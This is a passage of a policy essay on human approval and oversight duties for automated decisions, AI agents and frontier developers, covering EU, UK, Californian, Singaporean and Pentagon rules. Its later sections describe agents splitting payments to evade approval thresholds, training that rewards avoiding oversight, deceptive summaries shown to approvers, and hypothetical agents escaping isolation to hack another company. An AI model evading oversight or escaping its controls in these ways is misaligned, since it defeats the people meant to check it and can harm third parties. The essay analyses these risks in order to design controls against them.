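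The judgment closes the gap but makes it less certain where the law applies. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. The first refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a score that low. The second asks for payslips and lends to 40 of every 100 such applicants. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, and the second probably does not. SCHUFA has done the same thing in both cases, but its duties depend on how each bank uses the score, which it may not be able to see. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so applying a law that appeared to depend on a single word now requires evidence about lending habits.

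The same reasoning could apply to a company that scores job applicants and sells the scores to employers. The Court made such scores easier to challenge in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles behind the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

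After the 2023 judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its business customers considered the score important but not usually decisive by itself. It later announced a simpler score built from 12 criteria that consumers can follow. The new score may be a real change in conduct, but the judgment may not have been the main cause, since the old score had also drawn strong public criticism.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

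Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new provisions, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour).

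The Act lets organisations make most important decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health data. Whether someone gets these safeguards therefore depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

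This could perversely leave some applicants worse off because a person was involved in the decision. A bank that admits its loan refusals are fully automated must let a refused applicant ask for a human review. Another bank, whose clerk glances at each refusal for ten seconds, may claim that the clerk's involvement was meaningful. If nobody challenges that claim, the bank can refuse applicants without offering them a review under these provisions.

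A minister can limit such claims by making regulations under the Act that describe cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. For example, regulations could provide that review by someone who cannot change the outcome never counts as meaningful. This would turn part of the standard into a rule without a new Act of Parliament.

The main provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, and no court appears to have interpreted the phrase yet. It is still more likely to gain a clear meaning than the Ministry of Defence's "context-appropriate human involvement", because someone refused a loan can complain to the data protection regulator or sue.

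### What a Californian reviewer must know and be able to do

California's privacy agency finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions about housing, credit, education, work or health care must comply from 1 January 2027.

The regulations apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. They then define human involvement. The reviewer must:

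- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If one of these conditions is missing, the business must notify people before using the technology and explain on request how it reached a decision. It must also let them opt out or, in many cases, let them appeal to a person with the power to overturn the result.

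The definition is more useful to a designer than the word "meaningful". If the hospital in the earlier example used software to choose between job applicants, it could check the first condition against a recruiter's training record and the third against the job description. The second is harder to check, because "analyse" could mean reading a whole application or glancing at a score. Even so, a lawyer challenging a rejection would know which three things to ask about.

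The agency narrowed the rules before adopting them. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, such as a score that a manager uses as a key factor. The final version does not cover such a decision if the three conditions hold. The EU Court of Justice took the opposite approach in SCHUFA and looked at how strongly the lender relied on the score. A Californian loan officer who analysed every file but nearly always followed the score might satisfy the definition, while in Europe the score itself could still count as an automated decision.

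### Clinicians and insurance denials

California's Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025, bars AI, algorithms and "other software tools" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

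This is a better approval rule than one that requires only a doctor's signature, because it specifies what the doctor must consider. A doctor who never opened the patient's file, as reportedly happened at Cigna, could hardly claim to have considered the patient's history. An insurer would also gain little by arguing, as Cigna did in its lawsuit, that its tool is not an "algorithm", because the law also covers other software.

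The rule applies only to decisions that may harm the patient, so software can still approve care without a doctor. Suppose an insurer receives a million requests a year and would deny 80,000 of them. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing the denials takes about 13,300 hours, or full-time work for about eight doctors. Reviewing all million requests would take almost 100 doctors. The rule also gives the insurer a small reason to approve doubtful cases, because a denial takes ten minutes of a doctor's time and an approval takes none.

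But the doctors would see only cases the software had already marked for denial, which is likely to produce automation bias. The rule also leaves out many Americans with employer insurance, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

California's regulators do not appear to have announced any penalty under the new provisions. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth have not tested them, because they rely on other laws and concern earlier denials. Independent medical reviews may provide some evidence of whether the provisions are working. Many Californians whose insurer denies care can ask for one, and the state publishes the results. If insurers have become more careful since January 2025, outside doctors should be overturning a smaller share of their denials, provided that the kinds of patient who appeal have not changed.

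On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979, a related law that bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

### Dismissal by software

Newsom also signed Senate Bill 947 that day. He had vetoed its predecessor the year before, and LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025) records that the veto stood. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that unions sponsored the new bill and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and potential penalties. According to a press release on the California State Senate website, such systems had already made serious errors, including mistaken dismissals.

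CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) creates three situations. Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores packers by speed, and the software recommends dismissing a packer named Ana.

If the warehouse relies solely on the score, the dismissal is unlawful. If it relies "primarily" on the score, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. It may not use the score if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the score inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It must also tell Ana in writing that it relied primarily on the software, that a person corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. If the score was only a minor consideration, the law requires neither corroboration nor notice.

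A bright-line ban applies in the first situation, but an employer can avoid it by involving almost anyone. The real approval rule applies in the second, but it depends on the word "primarily", which the law does not define. A manager who read Ana's score and then spoke to her supervisor for five minutes could be unsure whether the score was still the main reason for dismissing her.

The duty to corroborate is also weaker than some descriptions suggest. PYMNTS reported that a manager must support the dismissal with "other evidence". CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) told employers that someone would need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The law lists these only as examples, and it also accepts "data that was collected or used to produce" the software's output. If Ana's scanner was faulty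 and missed a third of her parcels, a reviewer could confirm her low score from the same faulty scans. A careful reviewer would ask why her speed fell on the day she got a new scanner, but the law does not clearly require this.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier draft required an independent investigation whenever software assisted a decision, and barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input for employment decisions. The final law mentions online customer reviews as possible corroboration. Earlier drafts also covered the "deactivation" of workers and let workers sue. The final version protects "employees", so it probably does not help most app drivers in the position of those who sued Uber. It leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

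The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper hour-long review costs the employer $60, the penalty alone gives the employer a financial reason to do the review only if the chance of paying the penalty is above 12 percent. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law expects that the commissioner could order reinstatement, so the employer risks more than the civil penalty. But much will depend on how often the commissioner investigates. The law has no enforcement record because it does not apply until 1 July 2027.

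### What a regulator can prove

A missing approval is usually easy to prove from a log. The company may have falsified the log, for instance by letting one guard log in twice, but building access records and computer logs can often show this.

Inadequate judgment is much harder to prove. Suppose a company's software recommends 400 dismissals in a year and its reviewers reverse two of them. An inspector can conclude little from that 0.5 percent override rate, even though it looks suspicious, without knowing how often the software was wrong. The same is true of the approval rate for Anthropic's coding agent.

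Suppose an employment expert examines a random sample of 50 of the 400 recommendations and finds that the evidence did not support ten of them. That suggests about 80 unsupported recommendations in the whole year, though because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 45 to 130. Even if it was 45, the reviewers missed nearly all of them. If the logs also show that each review took 20 seconds, the inspector has a strong case, but building it has required an expert, access to personnel files and perhaps several months.

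*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar range of tests for Article 14 of the AI Act, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist costs almost nothing and can confirm that a hiring tool has a button for overruling it, but it reveals little about judgment. In an experiment, a tester could plant errors in the tool's rankings, like the hospital's fake invoices, and count how many the recruiters correct. This produces much better evidence, but few regulators could afford to do it for every product. They could instead require developers to run the experiments and then check a sample of the results.

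The burden of proof may matter as much as the form of the law. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, which helps explain why Uber's thin account of its reviewers was so damaging. Under Senate Bill 947, once someone shows that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the law. That gives employers a reason to keep good records before anyone complains, and CDF Labor Law advises them to document each human review.

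Placing the burden of proof on the employer reduces the main practical disadvantage of flexible standards, which is that breaches are hard to prove. An inspector might never manage to prove that a reviewer paid too little attention. If the employer must instead prove that the reviewer paid enough, it will want notes, reasonable review times and a few reversed decisions to show. But an employer could produce these records even when the reviewer paid little attention, so the inspector still needs to test some of the decisions independently.

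### What has changed in practice

Article 22 has changed how companies organise and defend their decisions. Uber told judges about its specialist staff because the law made their role important, and SCHUFA emphasised that lenders do not usually rely on its score alone. These examples do not show that the decisions became more accurate. A company can respond to a ban on solely automated decisions by adding either a careful reviewer or a nominal one, and the nominal one is cheaper unless a court is likely to look closely.

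The clearest changes have come where courts and regulators could name something specific that a company had to provide, such as a route to a human reviewer or an explanation of a refusal. This pattern favours fixed procedural duties. But the Dutch appeal judges could reject symbolic review only because they examined its quality, and the Court of Justice could apply the rule to SCHUFA's score only by asking how strongly lenders relied on it. If the courts had read "solely" mechanically, both companies would have escaped the rule. The European record therefore supports a fixed duty that courts interpret according to its purpose, at least where affected people can bring cases and companies have to explain their decisions.

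The other laws offer much less evidence. California's rule on medical denials has applied for almost two years, long enough for a study of appeals, but there seems to be no published comparison showing whether denials have become fewer or more accurate. Britain's new wording has applied for ten months. California's dismissal law, its definition of human involvement and Article 14 of the AI Act do not apply until 2027 or later, so nobody can yet say how well they will work.

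## Which actions of AI agents should need human approval

Europe's and California's rules on loans, dismissals and medical care each give a person a role in decisions about an individual. An AI agent's work may contain no single decision that stands out like this. Suppose the hospital replaces its payment software with an agent and tells it to keep suppliers paid and settle disputes. The agent takes thousands of steps a day as it reads email, corrects supplier records, writes to companies, searches old contracts and sends money. Someone has to decide which of those steps need human approval.

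### Approving everything or nothing

If the agent waited for approval before every step, a clerk would have to follow all its work, and the hospital would gain little from having it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she had to review each reply, she would be back to deciding each item individually, which she wanted to avoid.

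They also point out that harm can build up from steps that each look harmless. The hospital's agent might change a supplier's phone number on Monday, its email address on Tuesday and its bank details on Thursday, each time after a message that seems to come from the supplier. A clerk approving each change would see a routine correction, but together the changes redirect the supplier's money to a fraudster.

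A bare duty of "appropriate" oversight has the opposite fault, because the hospital could decide that a monthly audit is appropriate for an agent that did well in tests and require no approval for its actions between audits. A regulator might disagree, but probably only after money had gone missing. The agent's vendor would have little reason to object, since customers pay for agents that work without interrupting them.

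### Twenty harmful actions among 20,000

The benefit of requiring human approval for only some actions depends on how well those actions are chosen. In an invented example, an organisation's agents take 20,000 actions a day, of which 20 are harmful.

If people spend 30 seconds reviewing each of about 20,000 daily actions, the work takes 167 hours a day. Suppose the organisation has too few reviewers, so they hurry and stop only six of the 20 harmful actions, or 30 percent.

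Suppose software selects 200 actions a day for review and lets the rest through. Reviewing them takes an hour and 40 minutes. If the 200 include 18 of the harmful actions, and rested reviewers catch 80 percent of those, they stop an average of 14.4 a day. The table shows the results when the selection is worse.

| Harmful actions among the 200 selected | Harmful actions stopped, on average |
|---|---|
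| 18 of 20 (90%) | 14.4 |
| 12 of 20 (60%) | 9.6 |
| 7.5 of 20 (37.5%) | 6.0, the same as reviewing everything |
| 4 of 20 (20%) | 3.2 |

Let s be the share of harmful actions that the selection captures, r the share of those that rested reviewers catch, and q the share that overloaded reviewers catch when they review everything. Selective review stops more harm when

s × r > q.

Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful actions they see when they review only selected actions, but 30 percent when they review everything and get tired. If the selection includes less than 37.5 percent of all harmful actions, the organisation would stop more harm by having people review everything.

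An organisation with unlimited money could instead employ 21 rested reviewers to check every action. If they also caught 80 percent of the harmful ones, they would stop 16 a day, 1.6 more than selective review, but this would take about 165 extra hours of work. They might catch fewer, because people tend to miss rare targets, and only one action in 1,000 is harmful in the full stream, compared with nine in 100 among the selected actions.

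The example counts all harmful actions equally. If 18 are reminders with the wrong date and two are large payments to fraudsters, a selection that includes only the reminders would catch 90 percent of the harmful actions but miss nearly all the damage. A rule that always selects large payments to new accounts would catch those payments, which is the main reason to fix some approval points in advance.

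The organisation would also have to measure s. It could have people check 100 random actions a day that the software let through. If the selection misses two harmful actions a day, reviewers who catch 80 percent would find one harmful action about every four months. If it misses 15, they would find one about every two and a half weeks. Planting fake harmful actions, like the hospital's fake invoices, would be a faster way to measure s.

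### What Singapore and NIST recommend

Guidance published in 2026 mostly recommends requiring human approval only for some actions. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that people cannot approve every action as chains of actions grow longer. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Other actions can go ahead while people monitor them, review them in batches or use AI to help check them.

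The report makes developers responsible for building the means for an agent to pause and ask for approval, and lets the organisation using the agent choose which kinds of oversight to apply. If one agent delegates tasks to others, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep oversight consistent along the chain. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval to delete a file could hand the task to a second agent that does not.

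Bengio and colleagues also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If three in every 1,000 of an agent's actions were harmful, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing 1,000 actions without harm. Over 20,000 actions, it would cause harm about 60 times. A record of small payments is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle its first very large one.

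Singapore's government has gone further towards a list. It launched its framework for agents on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It suggests four triggers for human approval:

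- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in health care or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its work;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum price for purchases.

A programmer could write the second and fourth triggers as fixed rules, since software can usually recognise a payment or compare a price with a limit. The first and third require more judgment. Even the fixed rules can cover too much, because if sending any communication required approval, the research leader would again have to read every reply. But the framework is guidance, and it leaves each organisation to define its own approval points.

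IMDA also recommends that approval requests be short and state the risk. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require written reasons for approving as well as for rejecting. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If no approver is available, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the system should refuse the action.

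American guidance is less developed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidance but does not regulate companies, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the work (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). NIST also asked for public comment on agent security, including human supervision, access controls and how an agent should refer problems to a person. Comments were due by 9 March, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

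In their replies to that consultation, companies mostly warned against too many approval requests. Bengio and colleagues report that Microsoft argued agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person, while Anthropic and Perplexity both described approval fatigue as a central weakness. These companies sell agents and benefit from fewer interruptions. The evidence on hurried reviewers still supports their warning, but it does not show which actions NIST should keep on the list.

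### Article 14 and supervision after the fact

The EU's AI Act does not mention agents. Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems by what they do and avoids definitions that new designs would make obsolete. Whether Article 14's flexible duty of human oversight applies to an agent therefore depends on its use. The duty will apply to an agent that screens job applicants, which is high-risk, but usually not to one that pays a hospital's invoices or writes ordinary software, regardless of how much money or code it handles.

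The article requires effective oversight of the agents it covers while they are in use, but it does not require approval of each action. A company might therefore ask whether it could let a recruitment agent work all day and have someone check the results each evening.

The wording of Article 14 gives some support to this. It requires overseers to be able to "override or reverse the output", and an output can be reversed only after it exists. But overseers must also be able to interrupt the system, which they cannot do if they only check its work in the evening. Baum and colleagues argue that people can oversee an agent by setting its limits beforehand and inspecting its work afterwards, provided the limits also specify when the agent must stop and hand over to a person. They describe this approach as "arguably in line" with Article 14.

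That reading works best for actions that someone can undo. If the agent wrongly moves an applicant to the rejected pile, a recruiter can move her back. But if the agent has already emailed her a rejection and she has accepted another job, the ability to reverse the output no longer helps her. A regulator could therefore accept later review of the sorting but still expect human approval before the email. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, according to Nannini and colleagues, so companies had to decide for themselves which actions needed approval.

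### Candidates for a fixed list

Five kinds of action are the most plausible candidates for a rule that always requires approval.

| Action | Why a person should approve it | Where a simple rule goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Making a payment | Money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back | It holds up regular bills above the threshold and misses small frauds below it |
| Deleting data permanently | Nobody can restore the data | An agent can destroy a file by overwriting it, without using a delete command |
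| Publishing or sending something outside | Others can copy it within seconds | It stops hundreds of harmless appointment reminders |
| Gaining a new permission | It widens everything the agent can do afterwards | It does nothing about permissions that were too broad from the start |
| Changing safety-critical code | A fault may injure someone months later | Someone must first decide which code is safety-critical |

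Requests for new permissions may be the best candidate for human approval. Suppose the hospital's agent asks for access to the patient database to check whether a delivery arrived on a ward. That one decision determines whether the agent can read thousands of medical records, and such requests should be rare enough for someone to spend an hour on each. The rule on payments would likewise improve if it focused on new accounts. If the agent makes 900 payments a day and 15 go to accounts the hospital has never paid, a clerk could spend ten minutes on each new account in two and a half hours. After that, the agent could pay the regular amounts without asking. The clerk would also be checking the bank details, where the fraud in the earlier example occurred.

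Better design can shorten the list of actions that need approval. If a system keeps deleted files for 30 days, people can review most deletions later because the files can still be restored. Bengio and colleagues cite a proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. A law could encourage such designs by requiring approval only for actions that cannot be reliably undone. But developers would then have to prove that their undo function works, since restoring a supplier's old bank details does not recover money that has already been sent.

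Some products already use other controls besides approval and refusal. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Refusal is sometimes better than asking for approval. If nobody at the hospital could judge whether a change to an infusion pump's software was safe, any approval would be nominal.

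### The Pentagon's rule for AI-written code

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DoW), has adopted an approval rule of this kind. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, covers most of the department's software. It requires the armed services and defence agencies to review AI-generated changes according to risk. At a minimum, a person must review and approve any such change to "security- or safety-critical functionality".

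The instruction therefore combines a flexible standard with a fixed rule, leaving how to review most changes to judgment but always requiring a person for the riskiest kind. All AI-generated code must go through security testing and a review for flaws, but the instruction does not specify that a human must do this wider review. It also keeps developers fully accountable for code they generate with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to suggest that staff could be held responsible if things go badly.

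Which actions the rule covers depends on a term that its glossary does not define. Suppose an agent shortens a time limit in shared software from five seconds to two. One program applies the limit when loading a canteen menu, and another when waiting for an aircraft's altitude reading. The change looks trivial to the canteen program's developers but could be safety-critical for the aircraft. The rule protects the pilot only if someone knows that both programs use the same code.

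The instruction also excludes software funded as research or prototypes until it moves into acquisition or operational use. Defence organisations can apply for exceptions. The instruction refers applicants to a separate procedure but gives no test for granting exceptions. The rule is too new for there to be public evidence of how strictly people apply it.

The same department has long resisted a rule requiring approval of each engagement. Under the two policies, a person would have to approve an AI-written change to a missile's safety software, but not necessarily each target the missile attacks. The difference makes some sense, because a software change is usually much less urgent than stopping an incoming missile. The objection to approval rules therefore seems weaker for agents than for weapons, since many of the most serious actions an agent can take in an office are not urgent.

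### Who classifies an action, and how to split one

Someone, or some program, has to recognise the actions an approval rule covers. The agent itself is a poor choice, because if it has mistaken a fraudster's message for a supplier's, it will probably also label the resulting payment as routine. For higher-risk actions, IMDA recommends controls outside the agent's instructions. For example, an organisation can give an agent a tool that only reads records instead of telling it not to delete them.

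How easily software can classify an action depends on how the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) compares agents that call a defined function with agents that operate a screen by mouse and keyboard. A function call might name the operation, the account and the sum, so a separate program can recognise a payment and hold it. When an agent operates a screen, it only clicks at a point, and the program has to work out that the button there sends money. A law that fixes approval points might therefore also have to require agents to make payments through a function that other software can check.

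The organisation using the agent usually knows most about what an action would do, but it also wants the work done quickly. A manager annoyed by approval requests can reclassify a whole category of actions as low-risk. The law could limit this by setting a short list of actions that always need approval, which organisations could add to but not shorten.

How much control an approval rule gives humans depends on what each approval covers and how long it lasts. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, which IMDA describes, can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a type of command can last permanently for a project. One click may therefore cover thousands of later commands, just as approval of a mission may cover many attacks. Tencent tries to reduce the risk of such broad approval by having CodeBuddy ask again when a command resembles an approved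 one but looks suspicious, for example because it fetches a web page but also writes an unexpected file.

CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. In one example, it tells the user that a command will copy a database without changing it. A user who cannot read the command has to trust that explanation. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to show human approvers harmless-looking summaries. For payments, the approval screen should take the amount and account number directly from the bank instruction, so the approver does not depend on the agent's description.

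Even when an action is correctly classified, an agent can avoid the approval rule by splitting the action into smaller ones. Ten false invoices for £9,900 already passed under the hospital's £10,000 threshold. An agent could split a payment without any criminal intent. If it gets no reply to its request to pay a genuine £30,000 bill, and has learned that smaller payments go through at once, it might pay in four parts of £7,500. Nannini and colleagues list evading oversight as a risk of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system by rewarding results. If finishing quickly earns a reward and waiting does not, training could teach the agent to avoid the approval step.

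Adding up all payments to one supplier over a month would catch the payment split into four parts. The agent, or a fraudster who had misled it, could still use several suppliers or several agents, so the total would have to cover those too. Splitting is harder to catch when the steps differ in kind. An agent could publish a confidential file without taking any single step that is obviously publication, by copying the file into a shared folder, renaming the folder and then changing a setting that makes every folder with that name public.

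A rule could instead define publication by its effect, as any series of steps that lets outsiders read a file. This closes the gap, but someone must then work out the effect of each series before it is complete. Drafters can make this easier by requiring approval for the last step, the change that makes the folder public, and requiring the system to show the approver what the folder contains.

### Agents that get around their barriers

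Agents that escape their developer's confinement are a harder test for both kinds of duty. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests the hacking ability of 1,000 agents that are supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and several hundred of them use a flaw in the isolation to break into another company's systems. The developer discovers the attack a week after it ends.

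Requiring agents to get approval before entering an outside company's systems would make the attack a clear breach, but it might not prevent it. The agents are not asking for permission, so the rule would work only if a control they could not bypass blocked their connections until a person approved them. A person approving the start of the test would probably also believe the test was isolated. Reading the agents' messages one by one would be impractical, because 60,000 messages would take 500 hours at 30 seconds each, and someone would first have to find them.

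A flexible duty would cover more of what went wrong. A regulator could ask how the developer had tested the isolation, whether anyone was watching for unexpected traffic, and why the developer took a week to discover the attack. These are better questions than whether someone had clicked "approve". But a regulator would most likely ask them after the attack, so the duty would help the other company only if the developer had tested the isolation more thoroughly because it expected such questions.

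Approval is a weak defence against agents that find ways around their controls. A narrower fixed duty to keep any barrier or approval point outside the agent's control would help more. An inspector could test whether a system meets this duty without judging how attentive its human approvers are. Bengio and colleagues recommend something similar for shutdown mechanisms.

### Limits set before the agent runs

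Baum and colleagues develop an idea that Baum and Laux had left for later work, and conclude that people should do most of their oversight before an agent starts. Under their proposal, the person responsible for an agent first writes down its rules, limits and values, and when it must stop and refer a matter to a person. The agent then works within these constraints. Afterwards the person reads the records, sees what went wrong and revises the limits for the next run.

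Baum and colleagues base this partly on an older account of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long, because attention drifts, and it becomes less practical as the machine does more. They therefore put more weight on planning and teaching beforehand and on learning afterwards. They still want people to intervene during a run, but on terms set in advance.

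According to IMDA, a payroll agent built by Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, works roughly as follows. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most it can transfer in total. Protected hardware checks every action against those limits and blocks anything outside them. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them. The director makes one set of decisions a month, with time to think, and no clerk has to approve salaries one by one.

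This arrangement resembles an approval rule in which one approval covers a great many actions, since a person must authorise the payroll before it runs. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much one approval should cover.

Critics can reply that limits stop only what their author foresaw. If the payroll is £1 million and the director allows a margin of 5 percent, the ceiling blocks a transfer of £5 million but lets through £40,000 of overpayments. A human assistant might notice something odd and ask. Baum and colleagues accept much of this difficulty. They note that human staff absorb an employer's purposes through training and conversation, while an agent's employer has to state them explicitly. They also say the method can fail at four points: writing the limits, translating them for the system, getting the agent to comply, and inspecting the results. At the hospital, someone might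 forget to mention changes of bank details in the limits, or nobody might read the logs.

The evidence that agents stay within their limits is also thin. Zhu and Cai reviewed research and technical documents available by the end of August 2026 and found better evidence that agents can now do more than that they reliably finish tasks, recover from errors or act only with authority. They propose giving an agent more scope only when there is evidence that its authority is firmly bounded, that someone will detect failures, and that people can recover from them. A takeover button does not prove that a person has control. A preset limit is also no use if the agent can get past it, as with the isolation in the invented hacking test.

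Defenders of setting limits on agents can answer that an approval point would fail in the same way if an agent could get around it, and that setting limits at least makes someone answerable. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set an agent's limits must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. This is a moral claim, so a hospital that lost money would still need a law or contract to recover it.

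Each approach covers part of what the other misses. A ceiling on total payments works even when no one is available to review them, and a clerk who telephones a supplier before approving new bank details can discover a fraud that no ceiling would reveal. The harder disagreement is over actions on neither list. IMDA's advice to refuse any action without an approval policy would make the agent stop and wait, which is safe when it is paying a hospital's invoices but could be dangerous when it is keeping a power grid stable. A legislature could make refusal the default and require a developer who wants a different one to show, before the agent runs, that stopping would do more harm than continuing.

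## Fixed limits and flexible duties for frontier AI developers

A company that develops frontier AI makes far fewer decisions than its AI agents do, but each one matters much more. It decides whether to start or resume a training run, whether its own staff may use a new model, when to release the model, and how many people get access to the model's riskier abilities. A law could set limits the company may not cross, require a named person to approve each of these decisions beforehand, or require the company to manage their risks adequately.

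### The cost of approving a few large decisions

Kaplow's criteria favour a flexible standard for release decisions this rare, but only if it is cheap to apply. In a hypothetical case, six developers each make 25 release decisions a year, or 150 in all. A detailed rule on safe release that costs £2 million to research and goes out of date after a year is cheaper than a standard only if applying the standard costs over £13,000 more per decision than applying the rule. A developer could easily spend that on lawyers and specialists for one release, so drafting costs alone do not rule out a detailed rule. The greater difficulty is that nobody yet knows which test results would show that a model is safe.

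An approval rule avoids this difficulty because its drafters have to decide which acts need approval and from whom, but not what makes a model safe. Following the rule also takes little time. If five senior people spend two working days on each of a developer's 25 decisions a year, approval takes 2,000 hours, roughly one person's full-time work. Reviewing all 20,000 daily agent actions in the earlier example would take that many hours every 12 days.

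These approvers would also have weeks to decide and could read every test result, so haste is less of a problem than it was for the Patriot crews or Cigna's doctors. Their incentives are the larger concern, because an executive who refuses a release may drive customers to a rival. The Pentagon's senior review of weapons at least involves officials from different parts of the department, whereas a company's officers usually answer to the same chief executive.

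Drafters would still have to define the acts that require approval. Otherwise, a developer might give a model to 50 organisations, then 500, then everyone, and call only the first step a release. A rule could require new approval each time the number of users grows tenfold. This rule would be fixed and easy to check, but it would treat a harmless translation model the same as one that can break into computer networks.

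### Three state laws and a European code

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and many of the largest developers have signed a voluntary European code of practice.

| Law or code | Main fixed parts | Main flexible parts |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Size thresholds, a published safety framework, a report before each new model, 15 days to report a serious incident | How the developer manages risk under its framework |
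| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, but 72 hours to report an incident | The same, though a state office can make more detailed rules |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | The same, plus what counts as "substantial compliance" |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | Reports to the EU's AI Office, 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident | A commitment to proceed only if the risks are acceptable |

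None of the four appears to require a named person to approve a release. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer could give that decision to its chief executive, a committee or a product manager.

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York first planned to use a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The state now defines large developers by revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger, since a company with $400 million in revenue could build a more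 dangerous model than a company with $600 million. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed.

The reporting deadlines leave some room for judgment. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If engineers notice strange network traffic on 1 March and the company concludes on 20 March that a model caused it, the report is due on 23 March. A regulator who thought the company had delayed on purpose would have to argue about when a reasonable developer would have known.

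The main duties in the state laws are also looser than a duty to be safe. In the findings of SB 53, the legislature hopes that developers will take "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the law mainly requires them to publish what they do and keep to it, so each developer writes much of the standard it must meet.

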